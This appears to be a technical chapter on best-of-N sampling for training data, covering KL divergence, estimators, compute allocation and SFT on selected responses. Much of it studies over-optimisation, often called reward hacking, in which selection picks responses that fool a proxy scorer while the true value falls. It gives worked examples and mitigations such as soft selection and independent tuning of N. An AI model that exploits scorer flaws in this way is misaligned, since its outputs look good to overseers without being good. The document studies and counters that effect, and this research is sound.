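Given how far best-of-N moves the model, another policy might get more from the same divergence. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, answer this for win rate, assuming continuous rewards. A response's chance of beating one from the reference policy is its rank F, so the best policy maximises the average of F at a given KL divergence. The solution is

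π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(c·F(y)),

where a larger c allows a larger divergence.

This policy has a win rate of 67.6% at the same divergence as best-of-2, which has a win rate of 66.7%. At the divergence of best-of-4, the win rates are 80.4% and 80.0%. Gui and colleagues find that the difference is largest at N = 2 and always below one percentage point. The two policies are similar because best-of-N optimises the average of log F under a KL penalty, and log F is almost the same as F − 1 near the top of the ranking.

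Real models produce discrete responses, and Beirami and colleagues conjecture that best-of-N never does better with these than in the continuous case. In the two-output example, best-of-4 has a win rate of 0.719 at a divergence of 0.459. With continuous rewards, the win rate at the same divergence would be about 0.76.

These results apply to win rate as measured by the scorer that selects the responses. Win rate counts a narrow win as much as a large one, so Gui and colleagues consider it unsuitable when rewards have a meaningful absolute scale. KL divergence is also an incomplete measure of unwanted change. In their experiments with trained models, response length varied greatly, and the estimated divergence did not reflect this variation.

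Among policies at a given KL divergence from π_ref, the exponentially reweighted policy, proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β), has the highest average reward. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) compares it with best-of-N in a simplified setting. The model draws every token independently from the same distribution, the reward is the sum of per-token rewards, and N = e^(mδ), where m is the number of tokens in the response and δ is the KL budget per token.

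They first use the bound KL ≤ log N to show that best-of-N stays within the total budget of mδ. They then show that as responses get longer, each token's share of the best-of-N response approaches its share under the optimal policy, so the average reward per token becomes the same under both policies.

The last step uses a lemma that makes no assumptions about tokens. If a policy stays within the optimal policy's KL budget and its average reward is g below the optimal policy's, its KL divergence from the optimal policy is at most g/β. For example, a shortfall of 0.1 with β = 0.5 limits the divergence to 0.2. The reward shortfall per token vanishes, so the divergence per token does too, although the total divergence over the response may still grow.

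Like the extension by Balasundaram and Rameshwar, the theorem requires N to grow exponentially with length. Yang and colleagues also tested moderate N numerically. They generated random models and rewards with more than 1,000 possible outputs and compared the two policies at the same KL budget. The divergence between them stayed at or below 0.01 for every N from 1 to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5. This supports the view that best-of-N is often nearly optimal, but doesn't prove it for a particular reward model, because random rewards may not resemble learned ones.

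These results suggest that, with a good score, a developer loses little by using best-of-N to reach a given divergence, and can choose N based on the gain in reward. They do not establish a best value of N.

### Estimating the reward at many values of N

The average reward of best-of-N depends on the model's whole range of rewards. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) expresses it as

∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du,

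where Q(u) is the reward at rank u, so Q(0.9) is the 90th percentile. Raising N shifts the weight towards the top of the range. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that the gain from one more draw comes mostly from rewards near rank 1 − 1/N. Going from 16 draws to 17 therefore helps only if rewards are still rising around the 94th percentile.

Nakano and colleagues used one pool of responses to estimate the result of best-of-N for many values of N. This takes fewer samples than running best-of-N separately for each value, such as N = 4, 8 and 16. For a pool of M independent responses, the estimate is the highest reward in a group of N responses, averaged over every possible group of that size.

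There is no need to list the groups. Sort the rewards from lowest to highest and call them r_1 to r_M. Reward r_i is the best in a group if the other N − 1 members come from the i − 1 responses below it, so the estimate is

Σ_{i=N}^{M} r_i · C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N).

For the four answers to the train question, the sorted rewards are −0.6, 0.4, 1.1 and 2.3. For N = 2, there are six possible pairs. The reward 2.3 is the best in three of them, 1.1 in two and 0.4 in one, so the estimate is 9.5/6, or 1.58. The same four rewards give estimates of 0.80 for N = 1, 2.00 for N = 3 and 2.30 for N = 4.

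*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that the estimate is correct on average. Because the binomial coefficients become enormous for large pools, the paper rewrites the weights as products of small fractions to avoid numerical problems. An equivalent method starts with a weight of N/M for the top reward and works down, multiplying the weight of r_i by (i − N)/(i − 1) to get the weight of r_(i−1).

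If c of the M responses pass a verifier, the estimated probability that best-of-N returns a passing response is

1 − C(M − c, N) / C(M, N).

If 2 of 16 responses pass, the estimated chance that at least one of N = 4 responses passes is 1 − 1001/1820, or 0.45. Substituting the observed pass rate of 2/16 for p in 1 − (1 − p)^N gives 0.41. This second method underestimates the chance on average because the formula is concave in p.

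Averaging pass rates across prompts before applying the formula causes a larger error in the opposite direction. For three prompts with pass rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, applying the formula to the average of 0.5 gives a best-of-8 success rate of 99.6%. The correct rate is 85.5%, because best-of-8 often fails on the hard prompt. Applying the formula to each prompt and then averaging the results avoids this error.

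The estimates become noisy as N approaches M because the top response receives more of the weight, with half at N = M/2 and all of it at N = M. A pool several times larger than the largest N considered gives a steadier curve, as does using more prompts.

The method also works when one score selects the response and another evaluates it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) sorts the responses by selection score and applies the same weights to their evaluation scores. If selection scores tie, the developer can multiply the total weight of the tied responses by their average evaluation score, which corresponds to breaking ties at random.

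A noisy judge tends to overrate the response it selects, even if its scores are accurate on average. Suppose two responses both deserve 0.5, and the judge scores each 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. The higher of the two scores averages 0.55, even though the selected response is no better than the other. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, show that this bias disappears if separate scores are used to select the response and to evaluate it. If every available score has already been used for selection, one fresh score for the winner is enough.

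### Computation and the number of prompts

The cost of a best-of-N dataset grows almost in proportion to N. The model can process each prompt once and reuse the result, but it must generate every response separately, and the scorer must grade each one:

cost = prompts × [ prompt processing + N × (generation + scoring) ]

For 10,000 prompts, increasing N from 16 to 64 adds 480,000 responses to generate and score. This increase raises the maximum win rate from 94.1% to 98.5% and, if rewards are normally distributed, raises the average reward by 0.58 standard deviations.

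A developer could use the same compute to cover more prompts with fewer responses each. For example, 160,000 responses could be split into 16 for each of 10,000 prompts or 4 for each of 40,000. Studies of reinforcement learning give conflicting guidance. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an error bound that favours one response per prompt when all responses take the same compute. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that, with a fixed batch size on easy problems, larger compute budgets generally favoured more responses per prompt and fewer prompts. Neither result transfers directly to best-of-N, which needs at least two responses per prompt to select between. A developer would have to train on both versions of the dataset to find out which works better.

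### Giving some prompts more samples

N doesn't have to be the same for every prompt. With a verifier, the benefit of one more draw after k draws is

p·(1 − p)^k,

the probability that the first k fail and the next one passes. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) uses this expression to justify giving fewer samples to easy or probably unsolvable prompts and more to those that are hard but solvable.

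If the developer knows the pass rates, the best plan is to give each successive draw to the prompt where it adds most. With pass rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and 24 draws in total, the prompts get 2, 5 and 17 draws respectively.

| Allocation | Pass rate 0.9 | Pass rate 0.5 | Pass rate 0.1 | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8 draws | 8 draws | 8 draws | 85.5% |
| By expected benefit | 2 draws | 5 draws | 17 draws | 93.1% |

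Rewind-and-repeat with 2, 5 and 17 as its limits has the same success rate but takes only 11.4 draws on average. Much of the possible saving therefore requires predicting difficulty only to decide when to give up.

The gain from uneven allocation depends on how much the prompts vary in difficulty. In *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?*, Bae (2026) found this pattern in neural networks that solve routing problems and noted a parallel in language-model research. If every prompt had the same pass rate, an equal split would be best.

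In practice, the pass rates are unknown. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) treats allocation as a bandit problem, in which the procedure learns about each prompt's difficulty while it spends the budget. Other methods predict difficulty in advance. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that one such predictor needs retraining for each new domain, model, decoding strategy or budget. It also criticises methods that save computation only by sharing a budget across many prompts, since a live service may have to answer one request at a time. That objection matters less for training data, where the developer has all the prompts at the start.

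*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) tested a learned method for dividing samples among questions. With an average budget of three samples per question, it improved accuracy on MATH by 5.2 to 6.4 percentage points over a fixed allocation, depending on the model. On GSM8K, it improved accuracy by 1.9 points from 94.6%. The accuracy of all the methods levelled off beyond about three samples, because by then the questions were either already solved or too hard.

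A fair comparison of adaptive and fixed allocation must use the same selector for both, so that the effect of the allocation isn't confused with that of a better way of choosing answers. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) compares its adaptive method with a fixed N of 8 in this way. The method gave many MATH prompts fewer than eight samples but gave most GSM8K prompts all eight, so it did not save more samples on GSM8K, even though that dataset is easier.

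These studies measure the accuracy of answers, but a training set may need a different allocation. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) proposes a method for dividing samples among prompts in rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Prompts with few accepted responses give noisy estimates of how training should change the model's weights, so the method takes acceptance rates into account. A penalty reduces the allocation towards zero for prompts whose acceptance rates approach zero, so that they don't take up most of the budget.

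With a continuous learned reward, uneven allocation can make the result worse. The win rate on every prompt is N/(N + 1), however hard the prompt is, and each extra draw adds less than the one before. An equal split therefore gives the highest average win rate. Drawing 16 responses for every prompt gives 94.1%, while drawing 4 for half of the prompts and 28 for the other half gives 88.3%. The average reward, by contrast, increases most when extra draws go to prompts where the rewards vary widely. For normal rewards, doubling the standard deviation doubles the gain from each additional draw.

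## Choosing N when the score is imperfect

Real scorers sometimes rate a bad response highly, and every extra draw gives such a response another chance to be selected. Beyond some N, the true reward can fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. This is over-optimisation, which many papers call reward hacking. It comes from errors in the score, unlike the unwanted traits that selection can spread even when the scoring is accurate.

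### A scorer fooled by one response in 100

Suppose that one response in 100 fools the scorer, which gives it the top score of 1 although it is worth nothing. The other responses have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the scorer rates them correctly. If any of the N draws fools the scorer, best-of-N selects it and the true value is 0. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^N, and the best of N ordinary responses then has an average value of N/(N + 1). The expected true value is therefore

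0.99^N · N/(N + 1).

| N | Average proxy reward | Average true value | Selected responses that fool the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 47% |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 92% |

The true value peaks at N = 9 and N = 10, which tie exactly. By N = 64, it has fallen almost to the value of a single unselected response. A developer who looked only at the proxy reward would see steady improvement throughout.

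One more draw raises the value of the best ordinary response by about 1/N² and adds a chance q of drawing a response that fools the scorer. The gain and the risk balance when N is about 1/√q, which is 10 for q = 0.01. If only one response in 10,000 fooled the scorer, the best N would be about 100, so making the scorer 100 times harder to fool raises the best N only tenfold.

The usual accuracy test would give little warning, because this scorer ranks two random responses correctly 98% of the time. It makes a mistake only when it gives exactly one of them a falsely high score.

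The curve is fairly flat near its peak, and any N from 6 to 16 gives a true value of at least 0.80. Choosing N somewhat too small therefore lowers the true value only a little. N = 4 gives 0.77 with less than half the computation of N = 10.

### Measuring the decline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They scored 100,000 pairs of responses with it and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then ran best-of-N with each proxy and recorded the gold scores of the selected responses.

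The gold reward rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, they fitted the gain as

R = d · (α − β·d).

Here α and β are constants fitted for each proxy (this β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty). The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If the peak were at N = 16, the gain would disappear at an N of about 4,200 under this formula, a much gentler decline than in the worked example.

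Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when tested up to N = 60,000. α and β changed smoothly with proxy size, and larger proxies gave better gold scores. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training for four passes over the same data did not improve the gold score, but one pass over four times as much data improved it substantially.

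A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and so at a similar N. This gives some support for tuning N on a smaller policy and reusing it for a larger one with the same scorer, although the comparison covered only two policy sizes.

Reinforcement learning against the same proxies followed a different curve, R = d · (α − β·log d), and needed a much larger divergence than best-of-N both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. A divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy reward.

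The gold model makes the experiment affordable, but it is also a reward model built on GPT-3. Any mistake it shares with the proxies counts as correct, even if people would object to the response.

Later experiments found declines when the true reward was whether the answer was correct. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used the OASST reward model to select answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

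Better scorers reduce the problem. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* uses the gold-model set-up to show that combining several reward models reduces overoptimization. It also notes that enlarging the proxy is not always feasible, since developers usually build reward models from large pretrained models.

### How much optimisation the preference data supports

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they prove that the gain from any selection method is at most

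σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses in the model that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K has the same square-root shape as the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curve. The limit from M exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and about 2pM of those are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about responses they don't include, so no method can do better on average than picking the best of those 2pM.

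Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them, which produced up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, and it held for both best-of-N and exponential reweighting.

More data raises the limit slowly. Increasing pM from 10,000 to a million raises it by only about a fifth.

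Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the divergence in line with log(pM). Best-of-N has a divergence of roughly log N − 1, so N would grow in proportion to M. But the procedure they construct is guaranteed to keep improving only up to a divergence of about log(p√(2M)), which would make N proportional to √M. Doubling the data could therefore justify multiplying N by anywhere from 1.4 to 2. Because p is unknown in practice, a developer can use this result to scale an existing N but not to choose the initial one.

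### Is best-of-N a good way to use an imperfect score?

Two theoretical papers give different answers to this question. They measure both the scorer's errors and the quality of the result differently.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that the scorer has a small average squared error, ε², on responses from the reference policy. They judge the result by its average true reward, compared with that of some better policy π*. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that best-of-N falls short of π* by at most

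R_max · C/N + √(N · ε²).

R_max is the largest possible reward. C is the coverage coefficient, the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over responses drawn from π*. C is large when the better policy, π*, often gives responses that the reference policy, π_ref, rarely gives.

The first term shrinks as N grows, because more draws are more likely to include a response as good as those from π*. The second term grows because best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely, so the average squared error on selected responses can be up to N·ε². In the worked example, where ε² is 0.01, the second term is 0.32 at N = 10, while the scorer actually overrates the selected response by 0.10 on average.

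Even with the best choice of N, the shortfall can be as large as order ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that another algorithm can reduce it to order ε, which is the best any method can guarantee. For ε = 0.001, these shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

Best-of-N does reach order ε if π*(y)/π_ref(y) is bounded for every response, which is a stronger condition than being small on average. Pass-or-fail tasks meet this condition whenever the model sometimes passes. One optimal policy for such a task is the reference policy restricted to correct answers. It multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the average ratio and the largest ratio are equal.

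*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, which Sriraman and Block presented at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026, reaches a more favourable conclusion. It measures the scorer's error by how often the scorer orders two responses from the reference policy wrongly, counting half an error when only one of the score and the true reward has a tie. It judges the result by its win rate according to the true reward. With pairwise error ε_pw, the shortfall is at most of order

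N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N / log(1/ε_pw).

E_M measures how much of the better policy's probability exceeds M times the reference policy's. No algorithm that works by sampling and scoring responses can improve on best-of-N with a well-chosen N by more than a logarithmic factor.

Sriraman and Block argue that their pairwise measure of error suits best-of-N better than squared error does, because doubling every score leaves the selection unchanged but can greatly increase the squared error. A small error of one kind doesn't guarantee a small error of the other, though. If most responses are almost equally good, a little noise can scramble their order while the squared error stays tiny. Even with a small pairwise error, a scorer may select responses with a poor average reward.

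The best N can depend on whether we measure win rate or average true value. Suppose the responses that fool the scorer in the worked example are harmful and have a true value of −100 instead of 0. They still rank last, so the win rate still peaks at 0.82 when N is 9 or 10. But the average true value falls from about −0.5 at N = 1 to −8.7 at N = 10, and any N above 1 makes it worse.

Sriraman and Block's assumptions fit open-ended tasks where a reward model is trained on people's comparisons of responses. Huang and colleagues' assumptions fit tasks where the reward has a meaningful scale, such as money saved, and tasks where a rare bad response does much more damage than an ordinary mistake. The distinction mostly disappears for pass-or-fail tasks, because average reward and win rate then measure the same thing, and both papers find well-tuned best-of-N close to optimal.

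Both also find that best-of-N over-optimises when N is too large. The error term grows with √N in one bound and with N in the other. Neither paper covers how to obtain a good scorer. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies when preference data is enough to learn one.

### What happens at the top of the score distribution

An average error cannot show where the curve will turn, because as N grows, best-of-N selects more often from the few responses with the highest scores. At N = 64, almost half of the selected responses come from the top 1% by score.

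The quantile formula for the average reward also gives the average true reward if Q(u) is redefined as the average true reward of responses at rank u in the scorer's ordering. *Whether or Where?* proves that, as N grows, the average true reward changes direction at most as many times as Q does. If higher-scored responses are never worse on average, increasing N never lowers the average true reward. If Q rises and then falls, the average true reward has a single peak, and a developer can safely stop increasing N at the first decline. In the worked example, Q rises steadily over the lower 99% of the ranking and drops to zero in the top 1%.

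Whether Q falls at the top depends on the scorer's errors. A simple model treats the score as the true value plus independent noise. Gao and colleagues note that when both are normally distributed, the true gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain, equal to the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. If the noise and the true values have equal variance, half of the proxy gain is real. In this model, noise reduces the gain from selection but selection never lowers the true reward, so the model can't explain the declines they measured.

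*Whether or Where?* works out what happens with other kinds of noise when the true value has an upper limit:

- With normally distributed noise, the selected response approaches the highest possible true value as N grows.
- With Laplace noise, whose large errors are more common, the true value levels off below the maximum. For true values spread evenly from 0 to 1, it levels off at 0.81 if the noise has scale 0.2 and at 0.58 if the scale is 1.
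- With heavy-tailed noise, such as Student's t or Pareto, the true value eventually returns to that of an unselected response.

These differences come from how well an extreme score indicates the true value. Under normal noise, an error of 10 is far less likely than an error of 9, so a very high score is strong evidence that the response is good. Under heavy-tailed noise, the two errors are almost equally likely, so a very high score is only weak evidence.

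Best-of-N can also do worse than choosing at random. If the scorer's noise is normal but its spread depends on the response's true value, then as N grows, best-of-N converges to responses with the true value where the spread is largest. If the spread is largest for the worst responses, best-of-N converges to the worst responses. In a simulation with true values from −1.73 to 1.73, the true reward fell by as much as 1.94 from its peak by N = 512 and ended below the reward from random selection. A scorer can fail this way even if it orders 83% of pairs correctly.

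Yano and colleagues reach a related conclusion for tasks with right and wrong answers. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose each group's scores are normally distributed, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If σ_w is larger than σ_c, accuracy goes to zero as N grows, even if correct answers score much higher on average. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

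N = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

With a gap of 1 between the means, this N is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25. The two maxima meet at this N, and accuracy does not peak exactly there, but the calculation shows how sensitive the best N is to a modest difference in spread.

The same analysis explains why pairwise accuracy, the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, is a poor guide to performance at large N. Going from one draw to two improves accuracy whenever that probability is above one half. At large N, accuracy depends only on the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and wrong answers. Even when correct answers dominate there, the error rate falls only as a power of N if scores are normally distributed, while the chance that every draw is wrong falls exponentially.

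### How common the problem is

Yano and colleagues used six reward models that ranked highly on a 2025 benchmark to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, which is the condition under which best-of-N eventually fails as N grows. They take this as evidence that over-optimisation is common in practice.

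*Whether or Where?* found it to be rare. The paper tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving writing code, the top eighth of responses by score were worse on average than the rest of the pool. One of those reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, performed best at N = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. Three others reduced accuracy as soon as N exceeded 1, and the loss at N = 32 was 7.6 to 17.1 points.

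The two findings are compatible. A pool of 32 responses can't reveal a decline that begins at N = 1,000, and a larger spread among wrong answers doesn't show that the decline begins at a practical N. For datasets built with N of 32 or less, the lower estimate seems more relevant, except for code.

The best N can also depend on how a pipeline presents responses to the scorer. On MATH problems, the Tulu reward model worked best at N = 64 when it was given both the question and the answer. When it was given only the answer, the best N fell to 4 and accuracy dropped by 6 points by N = 256. Hiding the question but keeping the usual chat format produced no clear decline, so the unfamiliar format of the answer-only input may have caused much of the drop.

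### Selection rules that limit over-optimisation

In ordinary best-of-N, N determines both how many responses the developer can choose from and how strongly the score affects the choice. Several alternatives use a separate setting to control the score's effect.

Soft best-of-N gives response i a weight of exp(r_i/T) in its random choice among the N draws. A temperature T near zero gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very high one gives a random choice. For the four answers about the train, with scores of 2.3, 1.1, 0.4 and −0.6, a temperature of 0.5 selects them 90%, 8%, 2% and 0.3% of the time. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, show that if rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the KL divergence is at most

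log[ N / (1 + (N − 1)·exp(−R_max/T)) ].

As N grows, this limit approaches R_max/T, but the divergence of best-of-N can keep growing. Their theory and experiments indicate that soft selection helps most when the scorer is poor.

Pessimistic rejection sampling is the algorithm that Huang and colleagues prove optimal for average reward. It aims for the policy

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max{ 0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β }.

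A response's probability thus rises linearly, not exponentially, once its score passes the cutoff λ. The algorithm draws N responses and sets λ so that the weights average 1. It then applies statistical rejection sampling with these weights and returns the first response it accepts. For the train answers with β = 0.5, λ is 0.7 and the weights are 3.2, 0.8, 0 and 0, so the target policy picks the top answer 80% of the time and the second 20%. For a fixed β, the algorithm's guarantee does not get worse as N grows.

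Huang and colleagues compared the pessimistic method, using the best β, with best-of-8,192 on answers from the Phi-3-Mini model. With the weakest scorer, best-of-N lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.6% relative to the unselected model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With a stronger scorer, the gains were 12.1% for best-of-N and 12.0% for the pessimistic method. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because β was tuned and N was not. Sriraman and Block note that best-of-N with a tuned N mostly achieved higher accuracy or needed fewer samples in these experiments.

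Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule, which is to draw N responses and choose uniformly at random from the top N/M, rounded up. With N = 64 and M = 8, the rule picks one of the top eight. No response becomes more than about M times as likely as it was before selection, however large N is. They prove that this rule keeps the optimal win rate without over-optimising as N grows, and that pessimistic rejection sampling can be arbitrarily worse by that measure. Their argument is entirely theoretical, and they expect ordinary best-of-N to remain more popular where N is easy to limit.

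This rule is particularly convenient for training data because a developer who keeps the best K of N responses to each prompt already gets the same distribution of accepted responses, with M = N/K. Going from the best 2 of 16 to the best 8 of 64 gives four times as much data per prompt without selecting much harder on the score.

The next table applies the rules to the worked example with a very large N.

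| Rule | Setting | True value | Selected responses that fool the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | none | 0 | 100% |
| Soft best-of-N | T = 0.1 | 0.82 | 9% |
| Pessimistic rejection sampling | β = 0.03 | 0.85 | 8% |
| Random choice from the top 1/M | M = 7 | 0.87 | 7% |

I chose each setting to work well, which requires knowing the true values. A temperature of 0.01 would give a true value of only 0.49, and M = 50 would give 0.50. The example also favours the last rule, because every response the scorer overrates gets the highest score, and this rule weights the whole top group equally. Ordinary best-of-10 reaches 0.82 with far fewer draws, so the main advantage of the alternatives is that a large N no longer ruins the result.

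### Penalising unfamiliar responses

The rules above treat all responses with the same score alike. Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of responses on which the reward model is likely to be unreliable. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and its predictions are worse on unusual ones. Their method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each response's score, then selects the response with the highest adjusted score.

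| Test | Score alone, best N | Score alone, N = 512 | With caution, best N | With caution, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

The network helped on all three tests, although Yu and colleagues trained it only on GSM8K prompts. On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked even better, reaching 22.1% on BigBench-Hard at N = 512. The reward model was evidently a poor guide on those tasks, so part of the network's gain there comes from relying on it less. Favouring typical responses may also leave unusual but correct solutions out of a training set.

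### Tuning N against an independent measure

The most direct remedy is to measure the true reward on a sample of prompts and choose N from the results. The measure might be human ratings, a verifier or a much stronger judge. Because the developer needs it only for the sample, it can be one that would be too expensive to use on every candidate. It should not share the scorer's weaknesses, and a second reward model trained on the same comparisons may well overrate the same responses.

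After rating a pool of responses to each sampled prompt with the independent measure, the developer can use the weighted estimator for best-of-N to estimate the true reward at every N up to the size of the pool. These estimates are noisy, so picking the N with the highest one overstates the benefit. The developer should therefore choose N on half of the prompts and check its benefit on the other half.

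*Whether or Where?* tested a version of this procedure that limited N only if, on the first half of the prompts, the four highest-scoring of 32 responses were worse than average. This raised accuracy on the second half by an average of 0.85 percentage points over always using N = 32, and by 9.2 points in the six combinations where the top-scoring responses were bad. Soft best-of-N based on ranks did about as well, with gains of 0.68 and 9.2 points.

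The check on top responses was very good at predicting where a limit on N would help, but ordinary pairwise accuracy was nearly as good. The spread of the scores, which needs no labels, was a poor predictor. Yano and colleagues offer a method without labels that fits two normal distributions to a prompt's scores and treats the higher one as the correct answers. It stops sampling once the top score from the lower, more variable group is likely to match the top score from the higher group. With a reward model that was especially prone to over-optimisation, the method improved accuracy on the affected datasets and saved computation. It assumes that correct answers score higher on average, which a developer can't confirm without some labels.

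Measurements from a pool of 32 responses don't show that a larger N is safe. A scoring flaw confined to the highest-scoring 0.1% of responses can change the average true reward by at most 3% of its range at N = 32, but by up to 23% at N = 256.

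## Training on the selected responses

After a developer chooses N and the selection rule, the pipeline produces a dataset of prompts with accepted responses. Under ideal conditions, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on that dataset produces a model that reproduces the selection policy exactly. Real training runs fall short of this, so researchers have proposed other objectives for learning the same policy.

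### The ideal result

The SFT loss for one accepted response is −log π_θ(y|x). Its average over everything the selection policy might produce for a prompt is

E_{y∼π_sel}[ −log π_θ(y|x) ] = KL(π_sel ‖ π_θ) + H(π_sel),

where H(π_sel) = −Σ_y π_sel(y|x)·log π_sel(y|x) is the entropy of the selection policy. (To derive this, add and subtract log π_sel(y|x) inside the average.) Training can't change the entropy, so lowering the loss means lowering the divergence. The divergence reaches zero only when π_θ equals π_sel. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, SFT therefore ends at the selection policy, whether the rule behind it is good or bad.

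In the three-response example with N = 4, the selection policy is (0.0081, 0.6480, 0.3439). The reference policy has an average loss of 1.1326 on the selected responses, while a model that has learned best-of-4 perfectly has a loss of 0.6872. The difference, 0.4454, is KL(π_sel ‖ π_ref).

If the rule accepts exactly one of N draws, the KL divergence of the selection policy from the starting model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. Training can therefore reduce the average loss on new prompts, with responses selected in the same way, by at most 0.64 at N = 4 and 3.17 at N = 64. A larger reduction suggests that the candidates did not come from the starting model at the same sampling settings. On the training prompts, it can also mean that the model is memorising responses.

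This result depends on summing each response's loss over its tokens. Some code divides that sum by the response's length, and the policy that minimizes the loss is then proportional to π_sel(y|x) divided by the length of y. If the selected responses to a prompt are equally often 100 and 400 tokens long, the ideal model under this loss produces a 100-token response 80% of the time. Dividing the whole batch's loss by the batch's total number of tokens mostly avoids this, because every token in the batch still has the same weight.

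### Why real training misses the target

Best-of-N datasets usually contain one response per prompt, which gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the gradient. If the model trains on the same response repeatedly, it minimises its loss on that prompt by giving the response a probability of 1. Suppose a 400-token response has an average loss of 0.5 per token under the reference policy, or 200 in total. A model that memorises it has a KL divergence of 200 from the reference policy on that prompt, compared with at most 0.64 for the best-of-4 policy.

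SFT needs so much data because learning best-of-4 perfectly would lower the average loss by at most 0.64 out of about 200, or 0.3%. Most of the loss comes from variation in wording that selection did not affect, and the model has to learn the effect of selection despite that variation.

A model trained on selected responses can learn to reproduce the selection only by generalising across prompts. If selection favours short answers on half the prompts and long ones on the other half, a model that can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt will give a mix of short and long answers on both. Some of the scorer's choices may also be impossible to predict from the prompt. Suppose a model guesses at random among ten equally plausible answers, and a verifier identifies the right one. Best-of-64 succeeds 99.9% of the time, but training on the correct guesses doesn't help with a new prompt if nothing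 in the prompt indicates which answer is right.

Limited capacity causes another problem, because KL(π_sel ‖ π_θ) heavily penalises a model for missing responses that appear in the data. Suppose a prompt asks for a capital city and its country, half the selected responses are "Paris, France" and half are "Rome, Italy", and a very crude model must choose the city and the country independently. SFT makes each city and each country equally likely, so half of the model's answers are wrong, such as "Paris, Italy". Minimising KL(π_θ ‖ π_sel) instead gives a model that always answers "Paris, France" or always answers "Rome, Italy", which avoids wrong answers but loses one of the correct ones.

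Dai and Du (2026) call these behaviours mass-covering and mode-seeking in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*. A real language model conditions on the city when it writes the country, so it would not fail on this question. But it might learn the style of a difficult proof without being able to find the right steps.

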